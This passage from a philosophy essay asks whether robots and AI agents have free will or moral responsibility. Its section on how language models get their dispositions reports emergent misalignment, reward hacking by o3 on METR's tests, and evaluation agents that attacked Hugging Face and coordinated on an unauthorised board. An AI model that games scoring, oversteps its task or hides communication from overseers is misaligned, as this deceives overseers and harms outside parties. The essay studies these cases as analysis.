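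new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)

The 0.5 is the learning rate, which moves the value halfway to the latest reward. The designers also chose the rewards. A reminder earns +1 if the patient accepts it and takes the tablet, and −1 if the patient sends the robot away. Waiting always earns 0. Each robot tries both actions three times and afterwards chooses whichever has the higher value.

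The first patient is forgetful and glad of the help. The second has managed her own tablets for years and sends the robot away every time.

| Reminders given | Value of reminding, forgetful patient | Value of reminding, independent patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

The last step in the first home, for example, is 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.875. The value of waiting is still 0 in both homes. Each robot takes one action a day, so trying each action three times takes six days. From the seventh day, the first robot always reminds its patient, because 0.875 is more than 0, and the second always waits, because −0.875 is less than 0.

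The two robots run identical programs and differ only in a stored number. If an engineer swapped the numbers, the robots would swap their behaviour. The code reading is true of both robots, so it cannot explain why one speaks and the other stays silent.

The designers did intend the robots to adapt, and they could have predicted that some would remind and some would wait. But they had never met these patients and had no opinion about what either robot should do. Someone could defend the intention reading by saying that the designers intended each robot to do whatever earned more reward, and both robots do that. That defence is harder to maintain if the second patient's memory begins to fail a year later. Her robot still waits, because its value for reminding is −0.875, lower than its value for waiting. One accepted reminder would raise the value of reminding to 0.0625, just above that of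 waiting, but the robot never gives one, so the value never changes. The patient misses her tablets, which is the opposite of what the designers wanted. A careful engineer would have foreseen the problem and made the robot try the less promising action now and then, but these designers did not.

The origin reading has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that people's choices settle everything the robot does. This is false even in this example, because the outcome also depends on how good each patient's memory is, which nobody chose. The weak version is that everything the robot does depends on earlier choices by people, and that the robot adds no independent choice. The example gives no reason to doubt the weak version. The designers provided the starting values, the update rule and the rewards, the patients provided the reactions, and the robot calculated the results.

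### The Lovelace Test

Six years before the final version of his answer to Joy, Bringsjord helped propose a stricter standard for when a machine originates something. In the Turing Test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a human. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, objected that the test encourages trickery, because programmers can fool a judge while knowing that their program has no mind. They wanted a test that depends on the relation between a system, its output and its designer.

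Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, sets out the conditions. An artificial agent *a*, designed by a human *h*, passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

1. *a* outputs *o*.
2. *a* outputs *o* as the result of processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. *h*, or someone who knows what *h* knows and has *h*'s resources, cannot explain how *a* produced *o*.

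The second condition excludes, for example, a power surge that happens to print a line of verse. The third excludes a storytelling program whose author can point to the templates it filled in. This condition also covers anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, so a machine cannot pass merely because its designer has died or forgotten how it works. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a fuller wording, which requires the explanation to appeal to the agent's architecture, knowledge-base and core functions.

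Failing to predict an output is different from failing to explain it. Marks, a critic of strong claims for AI, grants in *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test* that programs often surprise him, and asks whether the programmer can explain the result afterwards. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020) likewise separates surprising results from creativity. The silent care robot clearly fails the Lovelace test. Its designers did not expect it to let a forgetful patient go without her tablets, but an engineer who opened the log would find three rewards of −1 and understand within a minute why it did so. A machine can therefore do things that nobody intended and still clearly fail the test.

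Riedl reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass the Lovelace Test. The criticism is that anyone with the resources to build an agent could, given enough time, explain what it produces. This applies even to an agent that learns, because the designer could work out what data it would have needed to produce that output. Wiener's concession that people can eventually understand any machine leads to the same conclusion.

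How convincing this is depends on what counts as an explanation. If developers only have to say that they trained a network on certain data by a certain method, and that the resulting weights produced the output, every machine fails. If they have to say why the network produced this sentence and not another, they often cannot for today's large models. Those models might then pass, whether the sentence is good, dull or garbled. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues that generative models which learn without supervision come closer to passing, because no expert is behind their output. It adds the requirement that the system distinguish itself from its creator and claim the work as its own.

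Human beings have no designer in the relevant sense, so the test does not strictly apply to them. But if scientists could build a human being cell by cell and follow every process in the brain, then by the reasoning Riedl reports, they could also explain that person's poems, and the person would fail the test. It would be odd to conclude that someone with an ordinary human brain had originated nothing because other people understood the brain so well. Bringsjord can avoid this conclusion by holding that persons are more than computers and that no such science is possible. But then the claim about persons supports his position, and the test adds little.

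Another problem with using the test to decide whether a machine has a will is that the third condition concerns what the designer knows. A machine could pass the test and later fail it, without having changed at all, because engineers had invented a better tool for examining its network. Whether the machine had a will of its own would not depend on what tools engineers had.

Later tests that borrow Lovelace's name no longer depend on whether the designer can explain the output. In Riedl's version, an evaluator asks for a type of work and sets constraints on it, and a referee vetoes any request that would be unrealistic for an average human. His example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. Riedl wrote in 2014 that no existing story generator could pass, but chatbots now routinely handle requests like this. In *The Lovelace Test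 of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 Polish participants with a background in cognitive or computer science to tell AI-generated images from human paintings. Under certain conditions, they did no better than chance. Passing these tests shows that the output is good or looks human, but leaves open whether everything in it came from people, which is the question in the origin reading.

### How language models acquire their dispositions

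Most AI agents today run on language models, whose behaviour people did not write in the way they wrote PERI's. A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that together turn a text into a prediction of the next word or part of a word. Developers write the code that trains and runs the network, but not the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the network's prediction with the word that comes next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The care robot's update rule adjusts a single number in a similar way.

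Further training turns this predictor into an assistant. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* attributes much of the recent progress to fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the training program adjusts the weights to make preferred answers more likely. Developers also reward models for completing tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes tests. To make an agent, they connect the model to tools. Its output can then run a command or send a message, and the result comes back as more text.

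Developers do write rules for these systems, both in documents used to train the model and in instructions placed before the user's request. But unlike a command in PERI's program, an instruction not to mislead users has an effect only to the extent that training has produced a network that responds to it, because no line of code makes the model obey.

Much of this training is what Turing called cheating, since developers adjust the model towards a character they intended beforehand. The better they succeed, the closer the intention reading comes to being true. A perfectly trained assistant would do what its developers intended in every situation they had thought about. The intention reading fails for present systems partly because the models often don't turn out as their developers intended.

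Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) produced a failure of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment*. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about the model's attitude to human beings. On a selected set of eight questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

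In a control experiment, the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This training did not produce the hostile answers. The difference suggests that the original model had learned something more general than a habit of writing bad code, although Betley and colleagues could not fully explain it. The experiment is strong evidence against the intention reading. It fits the weak origin reading well, because people selected all 6,000 examples and could remove the effect by changing the requests.

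Ordinary development also produces unintended behaviour. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in 2025 by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes runs in which models got high scores by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. In one case, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to write a faster program, but it found the answer the scoring program had already calculated and submitted that. METR found such exploits in 39 of o3's 128 runs on a set of AI research tasks, or about 30 per cent. On a larger set of software tasks, it found them in 8 of 1,087 runs, or under 1 per cent. METR thought the difference might be because the model could see the scoring function in the research tasks. When METR asked the model ten times whether this behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

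These runs resemble Wiener's war game. Training had rewarded high scores, but people wanted high scores only as a sign of good work. Nobody at OpenAI meant to build a model that would exploit the scoring program, but people did choose to reward models for high scores.

In a much larger incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised, and that hundreds had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. OpenAI had built and trained the agents and set them a hacking task, but had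 not asked them to attack an outside company.

### Which reading supports Bringsjord

The code reading is trivially true, because every computer with working hardware executes its code, including one that has just learned something its makers cannot explain. This does not show that a robot has no will, since it would also be true of a robot that had one, if such a robot were possible. Similarly, the fact that a nurse's brain does only what its cells do does not show that she has no will.

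Bringsjord should not rely on the intention reading, because it is false. Neither care robot contains a random factor, yet the one that stayed silent surprised its designers. Bringsjord thought PERI would need such a factor to surprise anyone. A learning robot's actions can also come from its experience, so he can no longer treat written commands and randomness as the only two possibilities.

That leaves the weak origin reading, which is true of every system described here and still supports Bringsjord, but he has to change two of his premises to use it. Because nobody writes the weights of a neural network, the premise that people write the program has to become that people write the program or choose the procedure and materials that produce it. The premise about the will has to be broadened to say that a robot exercises no will of its own if everything it does results from a design, a training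 procedure and experiences that it did not choose.

The broader premise is harder to defend than the original because it seems to describe humans too, which leaves it open to Sullins's parity reply. If Bringsjord answers that only other people's deliberate choices count, his case becomes weakest for the machines that are hardest to control. For example, OpenAI's engineers deliberately chose the training that produced the agents in the Hugging Face incident, but not the attack.

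## Determinism, chance and free choice

Bringsjord argues that whatever the robot PERI does comes from its program or from a random factor, and that PERI is not free in either case. Philosophers raised the same difficulty about human beings long before robots existed. Determinism is the view that earlier causes fix every event. If it is true, causes that existed before a woman was born settled all her choices, and it is hard to see how those choices are up to her. If some of her choices are not fixed by earlier causes, they seem to happen by chance, and what happens by chance is not up to her either.

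The general form of the dilemma does not mention robots:

1. Earlier causes either fix an act or leave it open.
2. If earlier causes fix an act, it is not up to the agent.
3. If earlier causes leave an act open, chance settles whether it happens.
4. If chance settles whether an act happens, it is not up to the agent.
5. Therefore, no act is up to any agent.

Bringsjord's argument is a version of the general argument from determinism, with "the program" in place of "earlier causes". The general argument fits a learning robot better, because the robot's experience is an earlier cause of its actions even though nobody wrote it. But Bringsjord wants his conclusion to apply only to robots, so he needs a premise that is true of robots and false of people.

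### Sullins's parity reply

Sullins thinks no premise treats the two differently. He calls socialisation a kind of programming through memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from one another, and concludes that humans are "no better off than PERI". As an argument, his reply runs like this:

1. If PERI is not a moral agent because things it did not choose gave it its aims, then no being with unchosen aims is a moral agent.
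2. Culture, environment, education and brain chemistry give human beings their beliefs, goals and desires, and nobody chose all of these influences.
3. So if Bringsjord is right about PERI, human beings are not moral agents.
4. Human beings are moral agents.
5. Therefore, having unchosen aims does not prevent a being from being a moral agent.

Sullins then concludes that robust free will, "whatever that turns out to be", is a red herring. Robots may not have it, but people may not either, so he is reluctant to require it for moral agency. This extra step works only for someone who is surer that people are responsible than that they have free will. Many people are, since they blame murderers without first deciding whether murderers have free will. But someone who is equally sure of both has no reason to drop the requirement. The reply also removes an objection without showing that PERI, or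 any other robot, is a moral agent.

Culture shapes a person less directly than code controls PERI. PERI's programmers could write the command for the exact act they wanted. Parents can tell a child not to hit her brother, but they cannot write the instruction into her, and she may ignore it or reject their whole outlook ten years later. A child also has hunger, affection and curiosity before culture influences her, and she can compare what she hears with what she sees. PERI has no such starting point apart from its code. Sullins describes parents as "a factor, but not the exclusive cause" in their children's moral decisions, and he thinks the same is true of programmers and autonomous robots, which is plausible for a robot that learns but not for PERI.

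*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* raises a related worry about an android whose programmer stores instructions in it and then leaves it alone. Assuming that this android would behave just like a person presupposes that programming can produce a being as capable as a human, which is part of the dispute. Sullins's comparison between PERI and a socialised adult risks the same mistake if it depends only on the word "programming".

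His reply survives in a more careful form, though. Brain chemistry is on his list, and it is not a teacher or a text. If determinism is true, a person's genes, brain, upbringing and present surroundings together fix what she does as completely as PERI's program and sensors fix what it does. The child who defies her parents does so because of other causes, such as her temper or a friend's example. Human causes are more numerous and more tangled, but they are still causes. Someone who thinks the tangle makes her free has already given up the premise that a fixed act is never up to the agent. (PERI's programmers also intended the result, and whether that matters is a separate question.)

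A sceptic about human responsibility would accept the comparison between people and robots but reject the premise that people are moral agents. Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites Derk Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky as sceptics about free will. Such a sceptic would say that Bringsjord was right to deny that PERI is a moral agent but wrong to think that people are. Sullins has no answer to this, because his parity reply assumes human responsibility without arguing for it. The sceptic could still lock up a dangerous man or switch off a dangerous robot to protect others, but would think that neither deserved it.

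### A power to originate acts

Libertarians about free will (unrelated to political libertarians) believe that people make free choices and that earlier causes do not fix them. They reject the premise that a choice not fixed by earlier causes is a matter of chance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two requirements that libertarians and other incompatibilists set for free choice. Some require that the agent could have acted otherwise with all the physical facts the same. Others require that the agent be the source of the act, in a way that rules out a complete set of causes existing before the decision. On the libertarian view, when a nurse freely decides to report a colleague's mistake, her past leaves her able to report it or stay silent, and she settles which she does.

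If people have this power and robots lack it, the parity reply fails at its first premise. Bringsjord's objection would then be that PERI has nothing except its unchosen aims and the machinery that carries them out, not that unchosen aims are a problem in themselves. This fits his 1992 book, in which free will is part of the case that persons are not automata. However, Bello, Bringsjord and their colleagues say that the book tackles these questions about robots "albeit tendentiously".

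Libertarians about free will must defend the claim that the brain leaves some decisions open at the moment of choice, which neuroscience could refute. Even if physics allows chance events among particles, those events may not affect any decision.

Luck is a harder problem. Suppose someone could rewind the world to just before the nurse decides and replay it a hundred times. She reports the mistake in 60 runs and keeps quiet in 40, though her thoughts and feelings are identical up to the moment of decision. Nothing about her explains the difference. Libertarians can answer that she acts for her own reasons in every run, or that she herself causes the decision, rather than some event inside her. Critics find the second answer obscure because it doesn't explain why she caused one decision and not the other.

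Bringsjord also needs a reason why no machine could have the power of free choice. *Machine Intentions* gives the general form of such arguments: an original agent must have a certain property, no machine can have that property, and so no machine is an original agent. If the property is only that earlier causes do not determine all of the agent's acts, an engineer can supply it by connecting a robot to a quantum random number generator. The libertarian therefore has to name a further property that no machine can have.

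Some accounts tie free choice to life. Hanna (2024), in *The Refutation of Compatibilism and Soft Determinism*, restricts real free agency to a certain kind of complex living organism, with capacities for consciousness, desire and choice. Farnsworth (2017), in *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, requires the agent to be a "Kantian whole", meaning an organisationally closed system, such as a body whose parts produce and maintain one another. The agent must also use an internal model of itself to predict the results of its possible responses, and choose among them by a goal it generated internally. Farnsworth thinks that living organisms are the only systems known to meet all his criteria, though a wide range of them do, not just humans. His view only partly supports Bringsjord, because his objection is to present-day robots and leaves room for a later robot that builds and repairs itself.

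### McCarthy's robots that can but won't

Compatibilists think free will can exist even if earlier causes fix every event, so they reject the premise that a fixed act is never up to the agent. They think whether an act is free depends on how its causes produce it. On their view, a man who jumps into a river to save a child acts freely, while a man who is pushed in does not, even if earlier causes fixed both events. In a survey List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists.

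John McCarthy (2000), one of the founders of AI research, applied this view to machines in *Free Will—Even for Robots*. He thought useful robots would need free will much like ours and that engineers would have to design it into them. His motto was "I can, but I won't," a remark by Sarah McCarthy, aged four. He distinguished between what an agent can bring about in a situation and what it knows about those options. A chess program has many possible moves but knows little about them as a set, such as whether they are becoming dangerously few. He added that a random or quantum element would make no difference to free will.

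McCarthy explains "can" using deterministic machines. In a simplified version of his example, a counter starts at 0 and adds every number it receives. A sender sends it 2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, so the counter shows 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but never 1. To find out what the sender can do, McCarthy disconnects its output wire and asks what would happen if other signals reached the counter through that wire. If a 1 had arrived at the first step, the counter would have shown 1. The sender therefore can make the counter show 1, but won't. A third machine on another wire can't, because the sender's 2 takes the counter past 1 whatever the third machine adds.

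To plan, a robot needs a notion of what it can do. Until it has finished reasoning, it has not worked out what it will do, so it can reasonably treat as possible anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

In McCarthy's account, what a person can do depends on where he disconnects the person from the outside world. If he cuts at the joints, the person can, oddly, jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would do it. If he cuts at the nerves, the limits of the muscles count, but the person can still ride a unicycle without having learned how. If he cuts further in, at an imagined "organ of will", a person who does not know the President's secret number cannot dial it. McCarthy did not think any one of these notions was the right one. Narrowing them further would lead to a notion on which people can do only what they actually do, making the word "can" superfluous.

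A libertarian will object that the sender, wired as it is, could not have sent a 1. McCarthy describes what would follow from a different signal but doesn't show that this sender could have produced one. The objection is stronger in cases of compulsion. A man who cannot stop washing his hands would stop if his nerves sent different signals, so by McCarthy's definition he can stop, provided the system is divided at the nerves. This sense of "can" is useful for planning, but it is too broad for deciding whether to blame someone.

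McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, asked for more than a range of possible outputs. The agent must work out the consequences of alternative actions and choose by comparing them. With two actions, *a*1 and *a*2, in a situation *s*, the rule is:

Choose(actor, *a*1, *a*2, *s*) = *a*1 if the actor prefers Result(*a*1, *s*) to Result(*a*2, *s*); otherwise *a*2

His example is "greedy John", who prefers more money to less and would have $2 million after one action and $1 million after the other. John's theory of results includes both outcomes but does not determine which will happen; his preference does. So a deterministic process makes the choice, using a nondeterministic theory of the options.

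By this standard, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system has free will. Two programs for noughts and crosses might play identically, one by looking ahead at the results of each move and the other by finding its moves in a table, but only the first would have free will in McCarthy's sense. He doubted that most animals have it, and proposed a test for apes. An ape moves a lever that sends a prize bouncing off six baffles, each set one of two ways, giving 64 arrangements. If the ape trained on 32 arrangements and then managed the other 32 without trial and error, it would probably be predicting where the prize would go.

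PERI has no free will of this kind when it runs a fixed command. It would have a little if it used its theorem prover to deduce the results of holding and dropping and then compared them, but not if it only proved that holding was advisable. McCarthy did not claim that this would make PERI blameworthy. He thought praise and blame need more structure, and he was unsure whether praising or blaming a robot is always artificial.

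### Nadeau and the theorem prover

According to Sullins, Joseph Emile Nadeau held that acting freely requires acting on reasons one has fully thought out, and that only an agent running on a strictly logical theorem prover can do this. The human brain contains no such prover, so by this standard humans are not free, though a suitably built robot could be.

Bringsjord and Nadeau reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of machine, since PERI with its prover is roughly what Nadeau had in mind. Their dispute depends on the premises, which the programmers supply and the prover never checks. A second proof could support a premise, but that proof would need premises of its own.

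Nadeau's standard therefore seems too strict for robots as well. If "fully thought out" means that the agent has justified every premise, no finite reasoner is free. If it means only that the agent reasons validly from premises it accepts, then a woman who works out that she must repay a loan is free too, even though her brain contains no theorem prover. Nadeau was right that reasoning is relevant to freedom, but he gave no good reason to deny freedom to everyone who reasons imperfectly.

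### List's three conditions

List proposes a standard that ordinary adults meet and sleepwalkers fail. He points out that a judge deciding whether someone freely broke a contract does not ask whether the defendant could break the laws of nature or had chosen everything that formed his character. According to List, a being has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
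- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action to choose from.
- Causal control: its intentional states are what make the difference to what it does.

List builds on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. Dennett sometimes defined an agent as any system whose behaviour this stance predicts well. List treats the stance's success as evidence that the system is an agent, much as the success of explanations that refer to gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

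People assume alternative possibilities when they explain actions. Political scientists explaining a vote assume that the voter had several parties to choose from, weighed them and picked one. Useful explanations of machines also tend to address why one thing happened rather than another. An investigator wants to know why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping, and explaining this by the car's goals assumes that both were options.

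For an agent to have causal control over an action, List requires that the agent would not have acted without the intention, and would have acted again with the same intention in similar circumstances. His example is voting "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote yes, he would not raise his arm. With it, he would still raise his arm even if the circumstances and the state of his neurons were slightly different. The intention therefore explains the vote better than the exact state of his neurons does.

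Determinism seems to threaten the requirement that an agent be able to act otherwise. Some compatibilists drop this requirement, but List keeps it and argues that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose engineers describe a care robot's state as "patient in pain, records disagree about the last dose". Two memory states fit that description and differ in one stored digit. The program always gives the medicine from one state and always calls a nurse from the other. Someone who knows every digit can deduce what the robot will do, but both acts are possible given only the engineers' description. List thinks the relevant possibilities are those at the level of the agent, because that is where people explain choices, and he denies that determinism in the circuits carries over to that level.

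An obvious objection is that the engineers simply don't know the digit. McCarthy would partly agree. He imagined superhuman Martians who could calculate a chess program's next move from its electronics, and he called the human player's view that several moves are possible an approximation. List gives the higher level more authority because he thinks the best explanation of an agent does include its options. A libertarian will not accept this, because she asks what the agent could do given all the physical facts, while List holds only the facts about its agency fixed.

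The chance half of the dilemma also applies here, because if a stray digit settles whether the patient gets medicine or a nurse, the choice looks like luck. List can say that the robot still controls the act through its intention, but the digit may have settled which intention it formed. His account is more convincing when the agent's reasons clearly favour one option. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict it, but he says that the choice is still up to him. Martin Luther supposedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church. List reads this as meaning that Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values. These examples also show that an agent can be free without ever surprising anyone, so Bringsjord should not have asked whether PERI could surprise its programmers.

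### Martela on language-model agents

Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, applied the same three conditions to existing systems. He told ZME Science, in *Does AI have free will?*, that it had struck him that large language models meet all three. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he argues that agents built from a language model with memory, planning and the ability to carry out plans have "functional free will". A system has this if observers need to assume it has free will in order to understand and predict what it does.

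Martela's two examples are Voyager, a real agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Minecraft is an open-ended computer game in which players gather materials and build things. Earlier language-model planners broke a high-level task into steps that followed the game's recipes. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that decides what to attempt next using an automatic curriculum, driven by what its makers call curiosity. Martela argues that the only viable way to explain either Voyager or Spitenik is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

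Martela does not claim that these agents are conscious or have "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. He uses List's theory, but List has reservations. List's own paper offers a way to think about the question and does not claim that current systems have free will. List would also drop the distinction between functional and physical free will, because it may suggest that the functional kind is a lesser version. In his view, free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind that a machine could lack.

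"Only viable" is a strong claim. Voyager's makers can say a good deal about its behaviour by describing how its curriculum picks tasks, and Martela needs to show that talk of goals adds something this description leaves out. Even if he is right, the goals may still have come from people. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he says that developers who instruct AI to behave in a certain way pass on their own moral convictions to it, which Bringsjord could cite in support of his argument from programming.

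### PERI and a present AI agent

List attributes free will to a system only if describing it as an agent is clearly the better explanation. PERI fails this test when it runs a fixed command, because "the program ends in the drop command" explains the event more simply than saying that PERI wants to destroy the Earth and believes that dropping the ball will do it. List treats thermostats and chess computers the same way, though he notes that the simpler description of a chess computer may not eliminate choice if it still has to mention the function that scores moves. PERI with a short list of premises and a prover resembles the chess computer, since anyone can read the premises and follow the proof. McCarthy, by contrast, attributed a little free will to chess programs.

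It is harder to deny that today's AI agents have intentional agency. In METR's test, for example, OpenAI's o3 copied the scoring program's answer. Supposing that the system was after a high score and had found out where the answer was explains this much better than listing the network's weights. That supports intentional agency, though not beyond doubt. Critics conclude that language models have no stable beliefs because they can give inconsistent answers to different prompts. List replies that beliefs might help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely an empirical matter. He cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and times.

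The same explanation gives the agent alternatives, because it shows why the model submitted the stored answer instead of writing faster code. Causal control is less certain. METR suspected that o3 cheated far more often on the research tasks because it could see how they were scored. If so, its behavior depended on what it knew about reaching a goal, as List's account would predict. But the model behaved differently from run to run on similar tasks, and List requires an intention to have the same effect in similar circumstances. Researchers could test causal control further by changing the agent's goal while keeping the network the same, and then changing only irrelevant wording. The agent has more control if its conduct changes with the goal but not with the wording.

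Another objection is that such agents act only when someone prompts them. The philosopher Sven Nyholm concludes that they are better understood as partners in collaborations that humans start, supervise and manage. List answers that a system can exercise free will while working on a task and lie dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. Any freedom belongs to the whole system that makes the choices, not to the computer it runs on.

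The agent probably meets List's conditions to some degree and PERI does not, so PERI is a poor stand-in for robots in general. But meeting the conditions would not make the agent responsible for what it did. List regards free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought that non-human animals largely lack. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will in his sense. A chimpanzee that steals a banana may well have chosen to, but nobody can fairly hold it guilty of theft, and the same could be true of an AI agent that chose to cheat on a test. List's requirement of free will conflicts with Sullins's view less than it seems to, because the free will that Sullins called a red herring was the robust kind, which List does not require either.

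## Whether having a designer removes responsibility

Suppose an AI agent really did choose to cheat on a test. Its goals still came from training that other people designed. Bringsjord could rest his case on that fact and leave determinism out of it. His complaint would then be that other agents chose the robot's goals and character, not that the robot's acts have causes:

1. If other agents deliberately gave an agent the values it acts on, and it had no part in the choice, it is not responsible for what follows from those values.
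2. Designers deliberately give a robot the values it acts on, and the robot has no part in the choice.
3. Therefore, a robot is not responsible for what follows from its values.

This version seems to escape Sullins's parity reply, because evolution and brain chemistry shape people without designing them. Manipulation arguments support the first premise. In these arguments, philosophers imagine a human being whose character someone else designed.

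### Four routes to the same murder

Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, tells four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. De Marco and Cyr (2024) explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that Plum meets conditions that compatibilists commonly set for responsibility. For example, his thinking responds to reasons, and he approves of the desires he acts on. The versions differ only in the source of his selfishness. The last column of the table adds an invented counterpart, a care robot that withholds an expensive drug to save its owner money.

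| Version | Source of Plum's selfish reasoning | Counterpart in the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Button | Neuroscientists press a button just before he thinks about what to do | Just before the robot decides, a remote operator sends a signal that makes it rank cost above pain |
| Programming | Neuroscientists program his brain at the start of his life | Engineers build the robot to rank cost above pain |
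| Upbringing | His household and community train him when he is too young to resist | Staff reward the robot for saving money before it can assess what it is learning |
| Ordinary life | Earlier events and the laws of nature, with no manipulator | The ranking arises from events that nobody planned |

Most people excuse Plum when the neuroscientists press the button. Pereboom argues that none of the differences between one case in the table and the next is relevant to his responsibility. It should not matter whether the neuroscientists act seconds or decades before the murder, whether people shape Plum by programming or by strict training, or whether the cause is a person at all. Pereboom concludes that if determinism is true, Plum is not responsible even in ordinary life. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

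Bringsjord cannot accept Pereboom's full conclusion, because it excuses human murderers along with robots. He has to stop somewhere above the table's last row and explain why. Most real robots resemble the Plum whom neuroscientists programmed or the Plum whom his community trained. The philosopher Susan Wolf, who denied that an android could be a responsible agent, imagined more direct control. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes her comparison of the programmer to a magician with complete control over someone's thoughts and movements. That is more like pressing the button again and again, so it fits a remote-controlled robot better than one whose programmer stopped intervening years ago.

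### The goddess who designed Ernie

In Alfred Mele's zygote case, all the interference happens before birth. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its present state and laws, so she can work out exactly what zygote will bring the event about. Diana assembles that zygote in a woman, and it grows into Ernie, who has excellent self-control. Thirty years later he deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

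The argument against compatibilism is short:

1. Ernie is not responsible for the act.
2. No relevant difference separates Ernie from someone who grew from an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything.

Diana's counterpart in robotics would be a programmer who foresaw everything a robot would ever encounter and chose its code to produce one particular act. PERI's programmers come close, since they picked the act themselves. The makers of a care robot choose its tendencies, and they cannot know which patient will ask for the drug or when. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that Pereboom's fallible neuroscientists are closer to human designers than an all-knowing goddess is. Diana's plan is also narrow. If she cared about only one of Ernie's acts, he might still be responsible for his other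 acts, so Mele suggested a version in which she plans everything Ernie does. Bringsjord needs something like this wider version because he denies that robots are ever moral agents.

Philosophers resist these arguments in two ways. A hard-line reply accepts that the manipulated agent is responsible. A soft-line reply excuses the manipulated agent but finds a relevant difference between that agent and ordinary people. Bringsjord needs a soft-line reply. He could say that people originate their acts and robots do not, but he would then be relying on libertarianism about free will, and the manipulation stories would add little to his argument.

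Adding chance does not remove the worry about manipulation either. De Marco and Cyr adapt Mele's story about Paru, a kind woman whom manipulators turn into a would-be killer overnight. The next day, it is undetermined whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills one of them, and many people would still excuse her. This supports Bringsjord's claim that a random factor would not make PERI responsible, and suggests that something about manipulation other than determinism leads people to excuse its victims.

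### Mele's condition on an agent's values

Mele thinks the relevant difference is how an agent acquired its values. He imagines two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day and enjoys almost every minute. Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought through over years. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Afterwards Beth loves her long days and, on reflection, fully endorses her new values. According to Mele, Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, though their present psychology doesn't differ in any relevant way.

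His requirement for an authentic value, one that is really the agent's own, has two parts:

- An agent holds a value authentically only if nothing compelled the agent to have it, except where the agent arranged the compulsion.
- A value is compelled only if the agent cannot shed it, meaning that the agent's own psychology prevents any voluntary step that would make it possible to get rid of the value or greatly weaken it.

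The exception covers, for example, a gambler who pays a hypnotist to give him an unshakeable dislike of casinos. Values can also be compelled even if they replace no earlier ones. Mele allows that a devil could create an agent with unsheddable values already in place, and he counts those values as compelled.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) apply this reasoning to machines. They note that critics usually point to some capacity that robots lack, such as feeling, and that roboticists then promise to build it. They therefore suppose that engineers have already made robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values and adopt the ones best supported by reasons. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because engineering these capacities is more like brainwashing Beth than like growing up.

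In their view, learning does not restore a robot's responsibility. A robot with no objective would do nothing and have no motivation to learn, so engineers have to supply a first goal, such as maximising a reward. That goal guides whatever the robot learns later, and the robot seems unable to give it up. The goal is therefore compelled, which undermines the robot's responsibility for acts rooted in it.

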